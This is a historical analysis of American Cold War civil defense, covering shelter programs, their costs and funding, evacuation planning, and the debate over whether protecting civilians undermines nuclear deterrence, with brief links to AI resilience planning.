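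Using existing buildings kept the cost down, but it put shelters where the large buildings were. Metropolitan areas of more than a million people had spaces for about three-quarters of their daytime population, compared with about a quarter in towns and areas with fewer than 250,000 people. Fallout shelters are most useful away from the targets, so the survey found the fewest spaces where they were most likely to work. The department wanted to ventilate more basements and add shelters to new buildings to fill these gaps.

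### How many lives, at what price

The department's booklet also contains the clearest official estimate of what shelters could do. The estimate assumed that more than 5,000 megatons would explode on American cities, industry and military bases, about two-thirds of it at ground level, where explosions produce the most fallout. It also assumed that 10% of people would never enter an available shelter, and that many others would arrive late or leave the safest areas too soon.

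Blast would damage 10% of the country's land, but lethal or dangerous fallout could cover about three-quarters of it. The population is more concentrated, so the explosions alone would kill about 29% of Americans, based on the department's survival rates at each level of blast. Fallout shelters could do little for these people, but most of the others would need one to survive.

The department gave the total cost of four programs and the cost per life saved. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of lives saved.

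| Program | Total cost | Cost per life saved | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters nationwide | $2.35 billion | $48 | 49 million |
| Blast shelters in 100 cities, fallout shelters elsewhere | $18.75 billion | $255 | 74 million |
| Fallout shelters nationwide, missile defense for 22 cities | $20.35 billion | $266 | 77 million |
| Blast shelters, fallout shelters and missile defense | $36.75 billion | $371 | 99 million |

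The average cost per life saved obscures how steeply the cost of saving additional lives rises. Going from fallout shelters to the program with blast shelters would save about 25 million more people for another $16.4 billion, or roughly $670 per additional life, fourteen times the cost per life of fallout shelters alone. Both figures are low partly because they assume that the attack happens. If the chance of such a war while the shelters lasted were 1%, the expected cost per life saved would be a hundred times higher, at $4,800 for fallout shelters and about $67,000 for the additional lives.

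The figures also depend on the enemy not adapting. The department itself warned that the Soviet Union might respond to missile defenses by attacking undefended cities. An attacker could also aim a second missile at the same place, and the same spending on blast shelters would then save fewer lives.

Heavier attacks made fallout shelters look more valuable. In the middle of the range of attacks that the department studied, shelters raised the number of survivors from 60 million to 110 million, and at the top of the range they raised it from 30 million to 100 million. Shelters saved more people in the heavier attack because the additional weapons spread fallout over more of the country. But even with a full shelter system, about 100 million of a projected 210 million people would have died in the middle case. Eisenhower had thought it useless to discuss recovery after losses of that size.

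In 1971 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the shelters could still save millions of lives in an all-out attack, despite a decade of huge growth in nuclear arsenals. This is evidence against the claim that shelters were useless, but it does not show that the United States could have rebuilt afterward.

### A bill dies in the Senate

To fill the gaps in the survey, the Kennedy administration wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions up to $25 for each new shelter space. In 1963 a bill to do this, H.R. 8200, went to a House subcommittee whose chairman, F. Edward Hébert, seemed eager to hear from its opponents. By Blanchard's account, the hearings changed the members' minds. The head of civil defense, Steuart Pittman, answered the objections point by point, while many of the opposing witnesses seemed foolish to the members.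 That September the House passed the bill, which also required shelters in suitable federal buildings unless they would be uneconomical, unnecessary or impracticable.

After it passed, the bill still needed money from the House subcommittee that controlled civil defense appropriations. In October 1963 the subcommittee cut a request for $346.9 million to $87.8 million and barred the agency from continuing to survey and stock shelters. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," said its chairman, Albert Thomas. He thought shelters didn't work, and liked to quote a mayor of Hamburg who had concluded from the wartime bombing that the safest place was outdoors. He also argued that corner drugstores already gave the country a medical stockpile.

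H.R. 8200 reached a Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson, who would not go ahead without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted it. Pittman later said that he asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to send Johnson a note to sign, and then telephoned the White House from outside the hearing room, but nobody called back. Jackson put the bill aside on March 2, 1964. Pittman drafted the public explanation, which said that Congress should decide on shelters and missile defense together. This protected the agency's morale by hiding the president's lack of interest. Pittman resigned within days.

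Civil defense then declined for more than a decade. The annual budget request fell from $358 million in Johnson's first year to $77.3 million in his last. Under President Nixon, the government stopped marking and stocking shelters and planned to resume only if a crisis came. A group that included Pittman and the physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner had warned Johnson in 1966 that waiting for a crisis was a "dangerous illusion", since a leader in a fast-moving crisis might find preparations too provocative to order.

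### Plans to evacuate the cities

Evacuation returned in the 1970s under the name "crisis relocation". Planners now hoped to send city residents to small towns during days of rising tension, instead of waiting until radar had detected an attack. In 1975 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, argued that evacuation could save lives if an attack seemed imminent, and that it would let the United States respond in kind if the Soviet Union emptied its own cities as a form of intimidation.

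Relocation plans cost far less than shelters. President Carter endorsed relocation in a 1978 directive. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), which advocates more spending, puts the program he approved at $2 billion over seven years. But his administration did not request a real increase in the next budget, and the 1980 appropriation was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

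In 1982 President Reagan proposed a seven-year civil defense program costing $4.2 billion, which included relocation plans for high-risk areas. More than half of the money would have come in the last two years, when annual spending would rise to $1.2 billion. The administration planned to spend $917 million in the first three years, but Congress appropriated $507 million. Funding still grew faster than inflation, but not nearly enough to carry out the program.

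The details of the plans were hard to take seriously. One would have sent 45,400 people from Fairfax County, Virginia, on a five-hour drive to Greenbrier County, West Virginia, more than doubling its population. Evacuees were to bring their own food, medicine, and tents or recreational vehicles. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, said of improvised shelters, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." The House Appropriations Committee supported more civil defense in principle but did not believe relocation would work.

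Relocation also depended on local governments, because the federal government could design the plan and pay for the planners but could not carry out the evacuation itself. Some local governments refused to take part. Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued in a booklet sent to residents that they would have nowhere to hide. A reluctant city could damage an evacuation plan more than a shelter program, because evacuation required police, bus drivers and host towns to cooperate within days.

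FEMA responded to the criticism by presenting civil defense as preparation for all emergencies, from tornadoes to nuclear attack. Two House subcommittee chairmen replied that FEMA had changed little except the names. Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1994, after the Cold War ended.

### Requests and appropriations

The table shows selected federal requests and the amounts Congress provided, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from Blanchard, the Department of Defense and the Heritage Foundation.

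| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403 | 31.75 | 8% |
| 1962 (Kennedy's additional request) | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% |
| 1963 | 695 | 128 | 18% |
| 1965 | 358 | 105.2 | 29% |
| 1969 | 77.3 | 60.5 | 78% |
| 1977 | 76 | 87 | 114% |
| 1983 | 252 | 147.8 | 59% |
| 1984 | 253 | 169 | 67% |

The high shares for 1969 and 1977 mostly reflect small requests. In 1977, for the first time, Congress gave more than the administration requested, but only because the White House budget office had cut the secretary of defense's $124 million proposal.

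Civil defense spending fell more steeply after Kennedy when adjusted for inflation. The Heritage Foundation puts spending in 1962 at almost $750 million in 1983 dollars. The 1977 appropriation of $87 million was worth about $142 million in 1984 dollars. Even after Reagan's increases, the $169 million for 1984 was less than a quarter of the 1962 peak.

Civil defense was also a tiny part of military spending. It averaged almost $65 million a year in Eisenhower's first term, less than 0.2% of the $38 billion defense budget that the Gaither panel cited in 1957. Its share was roughly 0.5% at its peak in 1962 and had fallen below 0.1% by 1983, when the United States spent more than $200 billion on defense.

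### The Swiss alternative

Switzerland built a national shelter system, which the United States only planned. From the 1960s, Swiss law required shelters in new buildings, and the country eventually had shelter places for its whole population.

A building mandate avoids several of the problems that defeated the American programs. The cost becomes part of the price of a building, so the legislature doesn't have to approve it every year and a hostile committee chairman can't cut it. Builders also keep adding shelters after a crisis has passed. But a mandate works slowly. If each year's new buildings held shelter places for 2.5% of the population, covering everyone would take forty years. That pace suits a danger that lasts for generations, but it is too slow for someone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

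American politicians considered mandates too. In 1959, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, proposed a law that would have made every homeowner build a shelter, but he withdrew it the next year under heavy criticism. This was much harsher than the Swiss mandate because it covered people who already owned their homes. The rule for federal buildings in H.R. 8200 was closer to the Swiss approach, but the bill failed. In 1969, Nixon only encouraged federal agencies to include shelters in new buildings.

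Switzerland's position also made shelters easier to justify. It was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so nobody could suspect it of building shelters to fight a nuclear war, and its shelters did not compete with a nuclear force for money or attention. It could also hope to escape direct attack and face mainly fallout from a war between its neighbors, the danger that cheap shelters handle best, whereas American cities were targets. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the Swiss success came from the mandate. It does show that a rich democracy can build shelters for its people if it keeps at it for decades, though no one knows whether the Swiss shelters would have worked in a nuclear war.

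### Why the American programs failed

Cost only partly explains why the shelter programs failed. Shelters on the Gaither scale would have pushed the federal budget into deficit. But by 1963 the department thought it could provide fallout protection for everyone for $2.35 billion, roughly a tenth of the Gaither price and about 5% of one year's military spending, and Congress still refused to fund it.

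The historian Edward Geist, who compared the American and Soviet programs, blames the American failure on domestic politics more than on technical, strategic or budgetary limits. He concludes in *Armageddon Insurance* (2019) that opponents in Congress blocked large-scale funding before public dislike of civil defense became a crippling obstacle. *Fear of Fallout*, the history in Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead calls lack of public interest the main reason the shelter movement ended.

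The dates support Geist's explanation. Congress cut the first funding request by 92% in 1951, a decade before the quarrels over private shelters and three decades before cities refused to plan evacuations. The explanation based on public attitudes fits private shelters better, since they needed no appropriation and most households chose not to buy one even when the president urged them to prepare. By the 1980s, disbelief had become a political force, and it was partly justified, because the relocation plans depended on unlikely amounts of warning and cooperation.

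Opponents of federal shelter spending had a respectable argument in federalism. The 1950 act made states and cities chiefly responsible for civil defense, and for years House appropriators cited this when they refused to pay for shelters. But states had little reason to spend heavily on protection against a foreign attack they could not prevent. Eisenhower's amendments later made the responsibility joint, yet in 1975 the White House budget office still used a version of the argument to stop federal civil defense money from going toward peacetime disasters.

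The strategic objection, that protecting civilians would undermine deterrence, probably came too late to explain the early failures. A Strategic Visions review of Geist's book reports that he found little historical evidence for it. According to *Armageddon Insurance* (2014), CISAC's summary of a talk Geist gave at Stanford, both superpowers followed domestic concerns, sometimes directly contradicting their declared doctrines. Blanchard gives strategy more weight in 1972, when Nixon reorganized civil defense around local emergencies three weeks before signing a treaty that limited missile defenses, but the steep decline had begun eight years earlier.

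Geist's explanation is compatible with presidents also having influenced funding. Congress funded Kennedy's full request when he made shelters a priority during the Berlin crisis, then cut his next request after the crisis had passed and his interest had cooled. Jackson stopped H.R. 8200 because Johnson would not ask for it. Congress's attention lasted months after each crisis, but the Gaither panel had expected a shelter program to take five years. Governments that fund AI resilience only after an alarming incident could easily repeat this pattern, especially if the work takes as long as building vaccine factories.

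The agencies' poor evidence also hurt the program. In 1951 officials could not say what it would achieve, and by 1963, when they could, Thomas had already made up his mind. The number of shelter spaces also overstated how well the program would have worked in practice. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that the country had identified more than enough fallout shelter spaces for everyone, but estimated that monitoring the radiation effectively would require training 2.4 million people during a crisis.

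### Whether shelters took money from prevention

Officials feared that shelters would compete with deterrence. McElroy told Eisenhower's council in 1958 that labor and materials should go to offensive weapons and active defenses. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that shelters would also hurt foreign aid, which he considered vital to winning the Cold War. The council accepted fallout shelters in principle, on the condition that they not turn Congress or the public against more important security programs.

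The budget record shows little sign that civil defense took money from the nuclear forces. At less than 1% of military spending, it was too small to have had much effect on them, and in 1958 the council chose deterrence over shelters. A program on the Gaither scale might have had a larger effect. Its $25 billion over five years would have equaled about 13% of the defense budget each year, and the panel expected higher taxes and a slowdown in highway construction to free steel, cement and labor. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that a small resilience program can exist beside a very large prevention program without draining its funding.

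There is even less evidence that shelters drew resources away from arms control. Negotiations cost little, and the United States signed its first major agreements with the Soviet Union while civil defense was shrinking. If Blanchard is right about 1972, arms control weakened civil defense, because American officials did not want to protect their cities while agreeing to leave both countries exposed to attack.

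Shelters may even have helped delay missile defense, another expensive program. McNamara argued that missile defenses would save few lives without fallout shelters, because an enemy could explode bombs on the ground upwind of a defended city and kill its people with fallout. Shelters thus complemented missile defense in the economist's sense. McNamara said he would never recommend missile defense without them, yet his office approved smaller and smaller requests for civil defense. Blanchard raises the possibility that McNamara doubted missile defense would work and made it depend on shelters that Congress would not fund so that he could hold it off without opposing it openly.

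Civil defense did lose money to preparation for natural disasters. From 1971 its managers promoted "dual-use" planning for both floods and nuclear war, partly because local officials wanted it. Total spending stayed near $80 million a year while inflation reduced its value. The share going to states and localities rose, and the money for shelters fell. Many local directors lost all interest in preparing for nuclear attack. In 1981 Congress allowed the use of civil defense funds for peacetime disasters only if this did not detract from preparing for an attack.

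## The argument that defenses undermine deterrence

Many Cold War strategists believed that protecting civilians could make nuclear war more likely. They reasoned that under mutual vulnerability, where neither side can protect its people from the other's retaliation, neither government has a reason to start a war because it expects its own cities to be destroyed. A government that could protect its people would have less to fear, so it might threaten its rival more freely, or even attack. The rival could anticipate this and build more weapons, or strike early in a crisis before the protection was ready. Both countries would then be less safe despite heavy spending.

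This reasoning probably came too late to explain why the early American shelter programs failed, but it shaped American policy on missile defense from the mid-1960s. It is also the most developed version of the claim that resilience undermines prevention.

The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the doctrine, summarized the case for it in 1984. Supporters argued that defending people and industry would set off an arms race, as each side worked to defeat the other's defenses. They saw defense as a sign that a country was preparing a first strike, since only a country that meant to start a war would want to reduce its vulnerability. In a crisis, they expected each side to put its forces on a hair trigger so it could fire before the other finished preparing.

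Some analysts also feared that civil defense would give policymakers the illusion that they could limit the destruction of a nuclear war, and so encourage them to take greater risks. Huntington passed this concern on to the White House in 1978 in *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, along with a summary of a review of civil defense for President Carter. On this view, exaggerated claims about shelters could do more harm than the shelters themselves.

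The argument therefore contains three claims, which predict different things.

| Claim | How protection does harm | What should happen if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Arms racing | The rival builds weapons to overcome the defense | Arsenals grow in response to defenses, and grow less when both sides limit them |
| Crisis instability | Striking first becomes more attractive to one side or both | Governments go on alert or prepare to attack when a rival starts protecting its people |
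| Emboldened leaders | Leaders who feel protected accept a higher risk of war | Better-protected governments take more chances in confrontations |

One claim can be true without the others. For example, a defense that would fail in a war could still provoke a rival who overestimates it. An effective defense could also embolden a government without causing an arms race, if its rival can't afford to respond.

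### What it costs to cancel a defense

The arms-racing claim depends partly on cost. Suppose the United States spends $1 billion on defenses that would save a million people, and the Soviet Union can put a million people back at risk for $500 million. If it does so, both countries are poorer, nobody is safer and the Soviet arsenal is larger. If the response would cost $3 billion, Soviet leaders might well decide against it. Strategists compare these costs using the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to offset each additional dollar of attack. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker.

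*Damage Limiting* (1964), a declassified U.S. Department of Defense study, calculated these ratios for a war in 1970. It covered civil defense, defenses against missiles and bombers, and strikes on Soviet missiles before they were launched. It assumed that each working Soviet missile would cost $25 million and that Soviet planners would know where the defenses were.

Missile defense was expensive because the attacker could add objects for the defender to shoot down. The study considered a system called Nike-X, whose interceptors would cost $1.25 million each and have an 80% chance of destroying an object. A Soviet missile aimed at a defended city might carry a warhead and ten other objects. A defender who couldn't tell which was the warhead would have to fire at all eleven. Firing two interceptors at each would cost $27.5 million, more than the missile itself, and the warhead would still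 have a 4% chance of getting through. The defender would also need a $400 million radar installation for each defended area, while the attacker could aim at undefended cities instead.

The table shows how many dollars the United States would have to spend to offset each additional dollar the Soviets spent while keeping a given share of American industry intact. The "Defenses only" column covers shelters and defenses against missiles and bombers. The last two columns add American strikes on Soviet missiles before launch.

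| Surviving industry (and population) | Defenses only | With strikes, if the Soviets put three missiles at each site | With strikes, if the Soviets put one missile at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (62%) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 60% (69%) | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% (75%) | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Suppose the United States wants to preserve 60% of its industry and the Soviet Union adds ten working missiles for $250 million. Using defenses alone, the United States would have to spend another $1.4 billion. If it could also destroy Soviet missiles on the ground, and the Soviet Union kept three at each site, it would need only $225 million. If the Soviet Union instead kept one missile at each site, the United States would need $500 million.

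The favorable ratios come with a danger, because American missiles could destroy Soviet ones on the ground only if the United States fired first, or if the Soviet Union attacked military targets and held back the missiles meant for cities. The cheapest way to protect Americans was therefore to be ready to strike before the Soviet missiles launched, the thing Soviet planners would fear most.

Fallout shelters perform much better. With no civil defense, an attack on industrial targets by 100 working missiles would leave half the American population alive. With fallout shelters for everyone, the Soviet Union would need 450 missiles to do the same damage. The next table shows what each additional American program would cost and what the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset it with missiles at $25 million each.

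| American program | Cost | Additional missiles needed to leave half the population alive | Cost of those missiles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.8 billion | 350 | $8.75 billion | 0.7 |
| Missile and bomber defenses for 15 areas | $9.3 billion | 170 | $4.25 billion | 2.2 |
| The same for 15 more areas | $8.1 billion | 150 | $3.75 billion | 2.2 |
| The same for another 30 areas | $12.7 billion | 60 | $1.5 billion | 8.5 |

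By this test, shelters were a good investment and missile defenses were a bad one. The result might be less favorable if the Soviet Union aimed at people instead of industry. But the Soviet Union may have had little reason to respond to shelters, because they did not protect factories. An attack by 400 missiles would leave 37% of American industry standing with or without shelters.

### McNamara's turn against missile defense

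Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led a larger study of damage limitation for the Pentagon in 1964. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalled that saving 70% of the population would have cost $28 billion, nearly half of it for missile defense. The Soviet force in that example cost $37 billion. The published ratio of U.S. to Soviet costs was 0.8, which favored the United States, but it rose to 1.7 at 90% survival.

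Kent's team then realized it had used the official exchange rate for the ruble, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When the team assumed they cost about as much as American ones, the ratio rose to about 2 at 70% survival and "probably" 6 at 90%. This change in the assumed price of a Soviet missile turned a race that the United States might win into one it would lose. Kent wrote this account more than forty years later, but the 1964 tables show the same sensitivity to assumptions.

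According to Kent, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded from the revised figures that the United States should avoid such a race. He noted that even if 70% of Americans survived, critics would point to more than 60 million dead. He suggested negotiating a treaty to limit nationwide defenses, which could prepare the way for limits on offensive weapons.

Kent remembered that damage limitation then disappeared from McNamara's written objectives, but that seems to be an exaggeration. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum from McNamara to President Johnson, still listed it as one of two basic aims and said the previous year's memorandum had too. But it came second to "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike.

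McNamara told Johnson that the Soviet Union could keep American deaths in the tens of millions or higher for substantially less money than the United States would spend trying to reduce them. His memorandum estimated the deaths from a hypothetical war in 1975 under different programs.

| American program | Total cost, including retaliatory forces | American deaths if the Soviets strike first | American deaths if the United States strikes first |
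|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defense as already approved | $18.2 billion | 130–135 million | 95–105 million |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $20.4 billion | 110–115 million | 80–85 million |
| Missile defense for 20 cities, bomber defenses and more offensive missiles | $44.9 billion | 80–95 million | 25–40 million |
| The same defenses for 20 cities, after a large Soviet buildup | $53.3 billion | 105–110 million | 35–55 million |

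If the Soviets struck first after the buildup, missile defense would save barely more people than shelters alone would without a buildup, at more than two and a half times the total cost. If the United States struck first, missile defense and the additional offensive missiles would still save tens of millions more people than shelters alone. Both comparisons slightly favor shelters, because McNamara assumed a Soviet buildup in response to missile defense but not to shelters. He acknowledged that nobody knew how the Soviet Union would react. That would depend on how much it wanted a reliable threat against the United States and what else it could do with the money. A cost-exchange ratio shows whether a rival can afford to cancel a defense, but the rival may still have better uses for its money.

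### Why an evacuation can look like preparation for war

The economist Thomas Schelling explained crisis instability with the example of a householder who surprises an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Anything that increases the reward for shooting first makes this fear more reasonable.

McNamara estimated how much different defenses would add to that reward. Under the approved program, striking first would save roughly 30 million more American lives than waiting for a Soviet attack. Fallout shelters would leave that difference at about 30 million, because they help almost equally whichever side fires first. Missile defense combined with more offensive missiles would raise it to about 55 million, because the American missiles would destroy much of the Soviet force and leave fewer warheads for the defenses to stop. These figures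 assume that Soviet leaders wouldn't fire at American cities until the American missiles had landed.

Evacuation creates a different problem because it protects people gradually, over several days. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) estimated that if the Soviets had only a few hours to prepare, an American retaliatory strike would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties. With two or three days to prepare, casualties would fall by more than half, mostly because of evacuation, and with a week or more they would fall to the low tens of millions. An American president who saw Soviet cities emptying would know that the threat of retaliation was weakening every day.

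The president would also know that evacuees are vulnerable while they are on the move. The review that Huntington summarized estimated that an American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after it was complete. Soviet planners could expect the president to know this. They would also face a deadline, since it was unclear whether they could keep people out of the cities for more than about a month while industry continued to run. A leader who had started an evacuation might feel pressure to settle the crisis or start the war before people had to return.

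Permanent shelters are less alarming in a crisis than an evacuation because they are already there. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is about to attack. Suppose also that a rival planning an attack would evacuate its cities 80% of the time, while one that was only frightened would do so 10% of the time. If the government sees an evacuation, it should raise its estimate of an attack to about 30%. Shelters built twenty years earlier would be there in either case, so they shouldn't change the estimate. These numbers are invented, but an evacuation will be alarming whenever it is more likely before an attack than at other times.

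Building shelters in peacetime can still look threatening because it may suggest a long-term plan to survive a war. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NSSM 244, U.S. Civil Defense Policy* (1976) argued that nobody could interpret a moderately priced program as an attempt to develop a first-strike capability if most of its protection depended on emergency preparations in a crisis. That may be right in peacetime, but such a program delays the alarming steps until a crisis, when an opponent is most likely to misread them.

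Evacuation is also hard for an attacker to offset. The 1978 review estimated that 80 to 90% of Soviet citizens would initially survive an attack after an evacuation, and that 70 to 80% would still survive if the United States targeted the evacuees. Evacuation, the measure that offered the most protection, was therefore also the most likely to frighten the other side in a crisis.

Neither superpower evacuated its cities during a Cold War crisis, so it is unknown whether an evacuation would have led to an attack. The CIA found no evidence that the Soviet Union had even practiced evacuating a large city.

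### The case for protecting people

Supporters of civil defense thought mutual vulnerability made American threats less believable. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that this promise would be hard to believe if keeping it meant national suicide. He reasoned that an American president who expected the country to survive would be more likely to keep the promise, so Soviet leaders would be less likely to test it. Kahn also insisted that nuclear wars could vary greatly in severity, and that a country that lost 20 million people would be much better off than one that lost 100 million.

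Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, applied the same logic to the Soviet Union. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, he warned that Soviet civil defense could have much the same effect as a missile defense system. He argued that if Soviet leaders could protect their people while Americans remained exposed, the Soviets could destroy American forces and then threaten American cities to discourage retaliation.

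In a 1970 article, "The Myth of Assured Destruction", the physicist Eugene Wigner rejected the premise that each side could count on destroying the other. By the mid-1970s the Pentagon had begun to plan for smaller wars. In January 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, announced that the United States would develop much more accurate missiles, which could destroy military targets with smaller warheads. The Pentagon suggested that civil defense could keep civilian deaths low in such a war. *Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell, 1976) discussed civil defense in such wars in *Physics Today*.

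Shelters would work best in a limited war, because most people would be outside the range of blast and the main danger would be fallout. The claim that shelters embolden leaders is also most plausible in such a war. An estimate of how many people shelters might save would matter little to a leader who knows that a war would destroy the country, but it could affect the decision to start a war if advisers promise few civilian deaths.

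In the 1978 review, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called civil defense meaningless because any protection would be minor compared with the destruction. Huntington expected the agency to add that the survivors would envy the dead, and replied that this was "something for the survivors, not us, to decide". He wanted "equivalent survivability", meaning that roughly equal shares of each country's people, leaders and economy would survive a war. The review estimated that 35 to 65% of Americans would initially survive a war in the mid-1980s, compared with 80 to 90% of Soviet citizens. A program based on evacuation could raise the American share to 60 to 90%. It would cost $1.6 billion over five years, about $925 million more than the existing program.

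The comparison overstates the gap in civil defense. The review expected 60 to 80% of Soviet citizens to survive even without an evacuation, mainly because American weapons would deliver less explosive power than Soviet ones. At the midpoint of each range, the Soviet advantage in survival was 35 percentage points with a Soviet evacuation and 20 points without one, so Soviet evacuation plans accounted for less than half of the 35-point advantage.

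Carter ended the review with Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41), which made civil defense part of the strategic balance between the superpowers. According to the Heritage Foundation, Congress agreed in a 1980 amendment that civil defense contributed to deterrence and stability in a crisis. Equality with the Soviet Union was a harder goal to accept, and during the review the National Security Council staff drafted a policy of "enhanced survivability", which promised only some increase in the number of survivors. President Reagan signed a more ambitious directive in 1982. It called for civil defense to help create the perception that the balance favored the United States, to make the country harder to coerce, and to save lives if deterrence failed.

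Supporters and critics agreed more than they seemed to about how protection affects leaders. Kahn wanted civil defense to make an American president more willing to act, which is what critics feared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made a similar case for missile defense to President Johnson. According to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting*, they hoped it would preserve the favorable balance of power that had helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis. They also thought it would show that the United States was not planning to strike first, whereas critics took missile defense as a sign that it was.

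Whether boldness prevents war depends on who becomes bolder and how the rival responds. An attacker may back down if only the country defending an ally feels protected, but if both sides feel protected, each may expect the other to back down. Nitze and Huntington's colleagues worried that protection would encourage the Soviets to take risks, so they could not easily deny that it might encourage Americans to do the same.

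### What the Soviet program could do

Soviet civil defense is the best test of the emboldening claim, because it was much larger than the American program. The CIA estimated the Soviet program had more than 100,000 full-time staff. It involved at least 16 million people, including everyone in civilian units, though many barely took part. The Soviet Union had built more than 15,000 blast-resistant shelters, enough for 10 to 20 million people. It probably had protected space for nearly all of its 110,000 leaders and civil defense officials.

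The Soviet Union spent about 400 million rubles on full-time civil defense staff, military civil defense units and shelter construction in 1976, less than 1% of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defense spending. The same staff, units and construction would have cost about $2 billion in the United States, where the federal government was spending roughly $140 million a year on civil defense in 1978. But about 70% of the $2 billion would have gone to personnel, who cost much more in the United States, so the dollar figure overstates the Soviet effort.

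The program also had serious gaps. Its shelters could hold only 10 to 20% of the people in cities with more than 100,000 residents. The CIA expected the share to reach 15 to 30% by 1985, but the number of people without shelter would still rise because of urban growth. The government had done little to disperse industry, and often put new factories beside old ones. Managers were reluctant to spare workers for civil defense, and many citizens didn't take it seriously.

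The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders almost certainly thought civil defense would improve their chances of surviving a war. But they couldn't be confident how much protection it would provide, and no amount of preparation could prevent massive damage to the economy. The agency therefore did not believe the existing program would embolden Soviet leaders to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack. Another intelligence summary, published by the National Security Archive, reached the same judgment. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was even more skeptical about what Soviet civil defense could do.

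Later intelligence analysts thought that Soviet leaders saw the civil defense program as an advantage over the United States. But in a 1980s memorandum, also released as the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense*, they expected military, political and other factors to shape Soviet decisions in a crisis.

These judgments count against the emboldening claim, but the CIA inferred what Soviet leaders would do from what their defenses could do and how uncertain the results would be. It hadn't seen them choose between war and peace while their people were in shelters. It also judged only the defenses that existed in 1978. Leaders might respond differently to a program they could trust to protect nearly everyone, since much of the CIA's reasoning rested on Soviet leaders' doubts about their defenses.

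### Missile defense and the arms race

The best evidence that defenses lead to arms racing comes from American decisions about missiles. McNamara's 1965 memorandum recommended continuing work on Poseidon, a new submarine-launched missile, and on decoys and other devices to get past Soviet missile defenses. It did so even though the defenses around Moscow were unfinished and American intelligence wasn't sure whether a second Soviet system was meant to stop missiles or aircraft.

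Kent describes a similar decision about Minuteman III, a land-based missile. Two large warheads would have had about the same destructive power as three smaller ones. Kent recommended three, partly because they would give a missile defense more objects to stop and leave room for lighter decoys. Missile defense therefore influenced how many warheads the United States put on each missile.

Soviet defenses also increased the pressure on the United States to build its own. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the system around Moscow and the unexpectedly fast growth in Soviet long-range missiles among the events that had made the decision on American defenses urgent. The missile growth is harder to blame on American defenses, because the United States had not yet decided to deploy any. Soviet leaders also had a strong reason to build more missiles in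 any case, since in mid-1965 the United States had 854 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 224.

Shelters had much less effect on weapons. In the 1978 review, supporters of abandoning civil defense suggested that the United States could adjust its forces or targets to cancel any Soviet improvements. The review also examined exploding more weapons near the ground, which could kill another 15 million people through fallout. But most agencies involved favored protecting more Americans instead. If Soviet shelters set off a race, it was mainly in evacuation planning, and Congress never funded much of it.

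In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each two missile defense sites with no more than 100 launchers per site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. The United States completed its site and then shut it down in 1976. The treaty did not limit shelters or evacuation plans.

In the Pentagon's 1964 study, fallout shelters raised the share of Americans who would survive an attack by 400 missiles from 30% to 52%. Spending another $9.3 billion on missile and bomber defenses raised it only to 58%. If the aim had been to keep civilians exposed, the negotiators would have had more reason to limit shelters. They limited missile defenses instead, which suggests that they worried less about the survival of civilians than about a system that could stop retaliatory missiles and protect industry as well.

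The treaty may have left out civil defense for other reasons. Large radars and missile launchers are easier to count than basement shelters, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up far more civil defense than the United States. Still, both governments agreed to limit missile defense while leaving each other free to build shelters, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any protection of civilians endangers deterrence.

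The treaty also didn't stop the arms race. Both countries kept adding warheads through the 1970s, even though neither had a nationwide missile defense to overcome. The United States had decided to put several warheads on each missile partly to get past missile defenses, and it did not reverse that decision after the treaty removed most of that reason.

Of the three claims, the one about arms racing has the strongest evidence, but only for missile defense. Crisis instability is plausible for large evacuations and for missile defenses combined with the ability to destroy the other side's missiles, but no crisis has tested this. The evidence that defenses embolden leaders is the weakest, although supporters of protection expected and wanted some of that effect. There is little reason in the record to think that shelters built slowly in peacetime made war more likely.

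## How AI resilience looks to a rival state

The Cold War objection to protecting civilians rested on the assumption that two governments each held back because their own people were exposed. In most of the disasters that AI resilience planners prepare for, there is no such standoff, and leaving the public unprotected deters no one. A ransomware gang has no population of its own at risk, and it attacks hospitals partly because they are easy to break into. A terrorist with a pathogen has little to fear from retaliation, and threats cannot deter an AI agent from damaging a water utility by accident.

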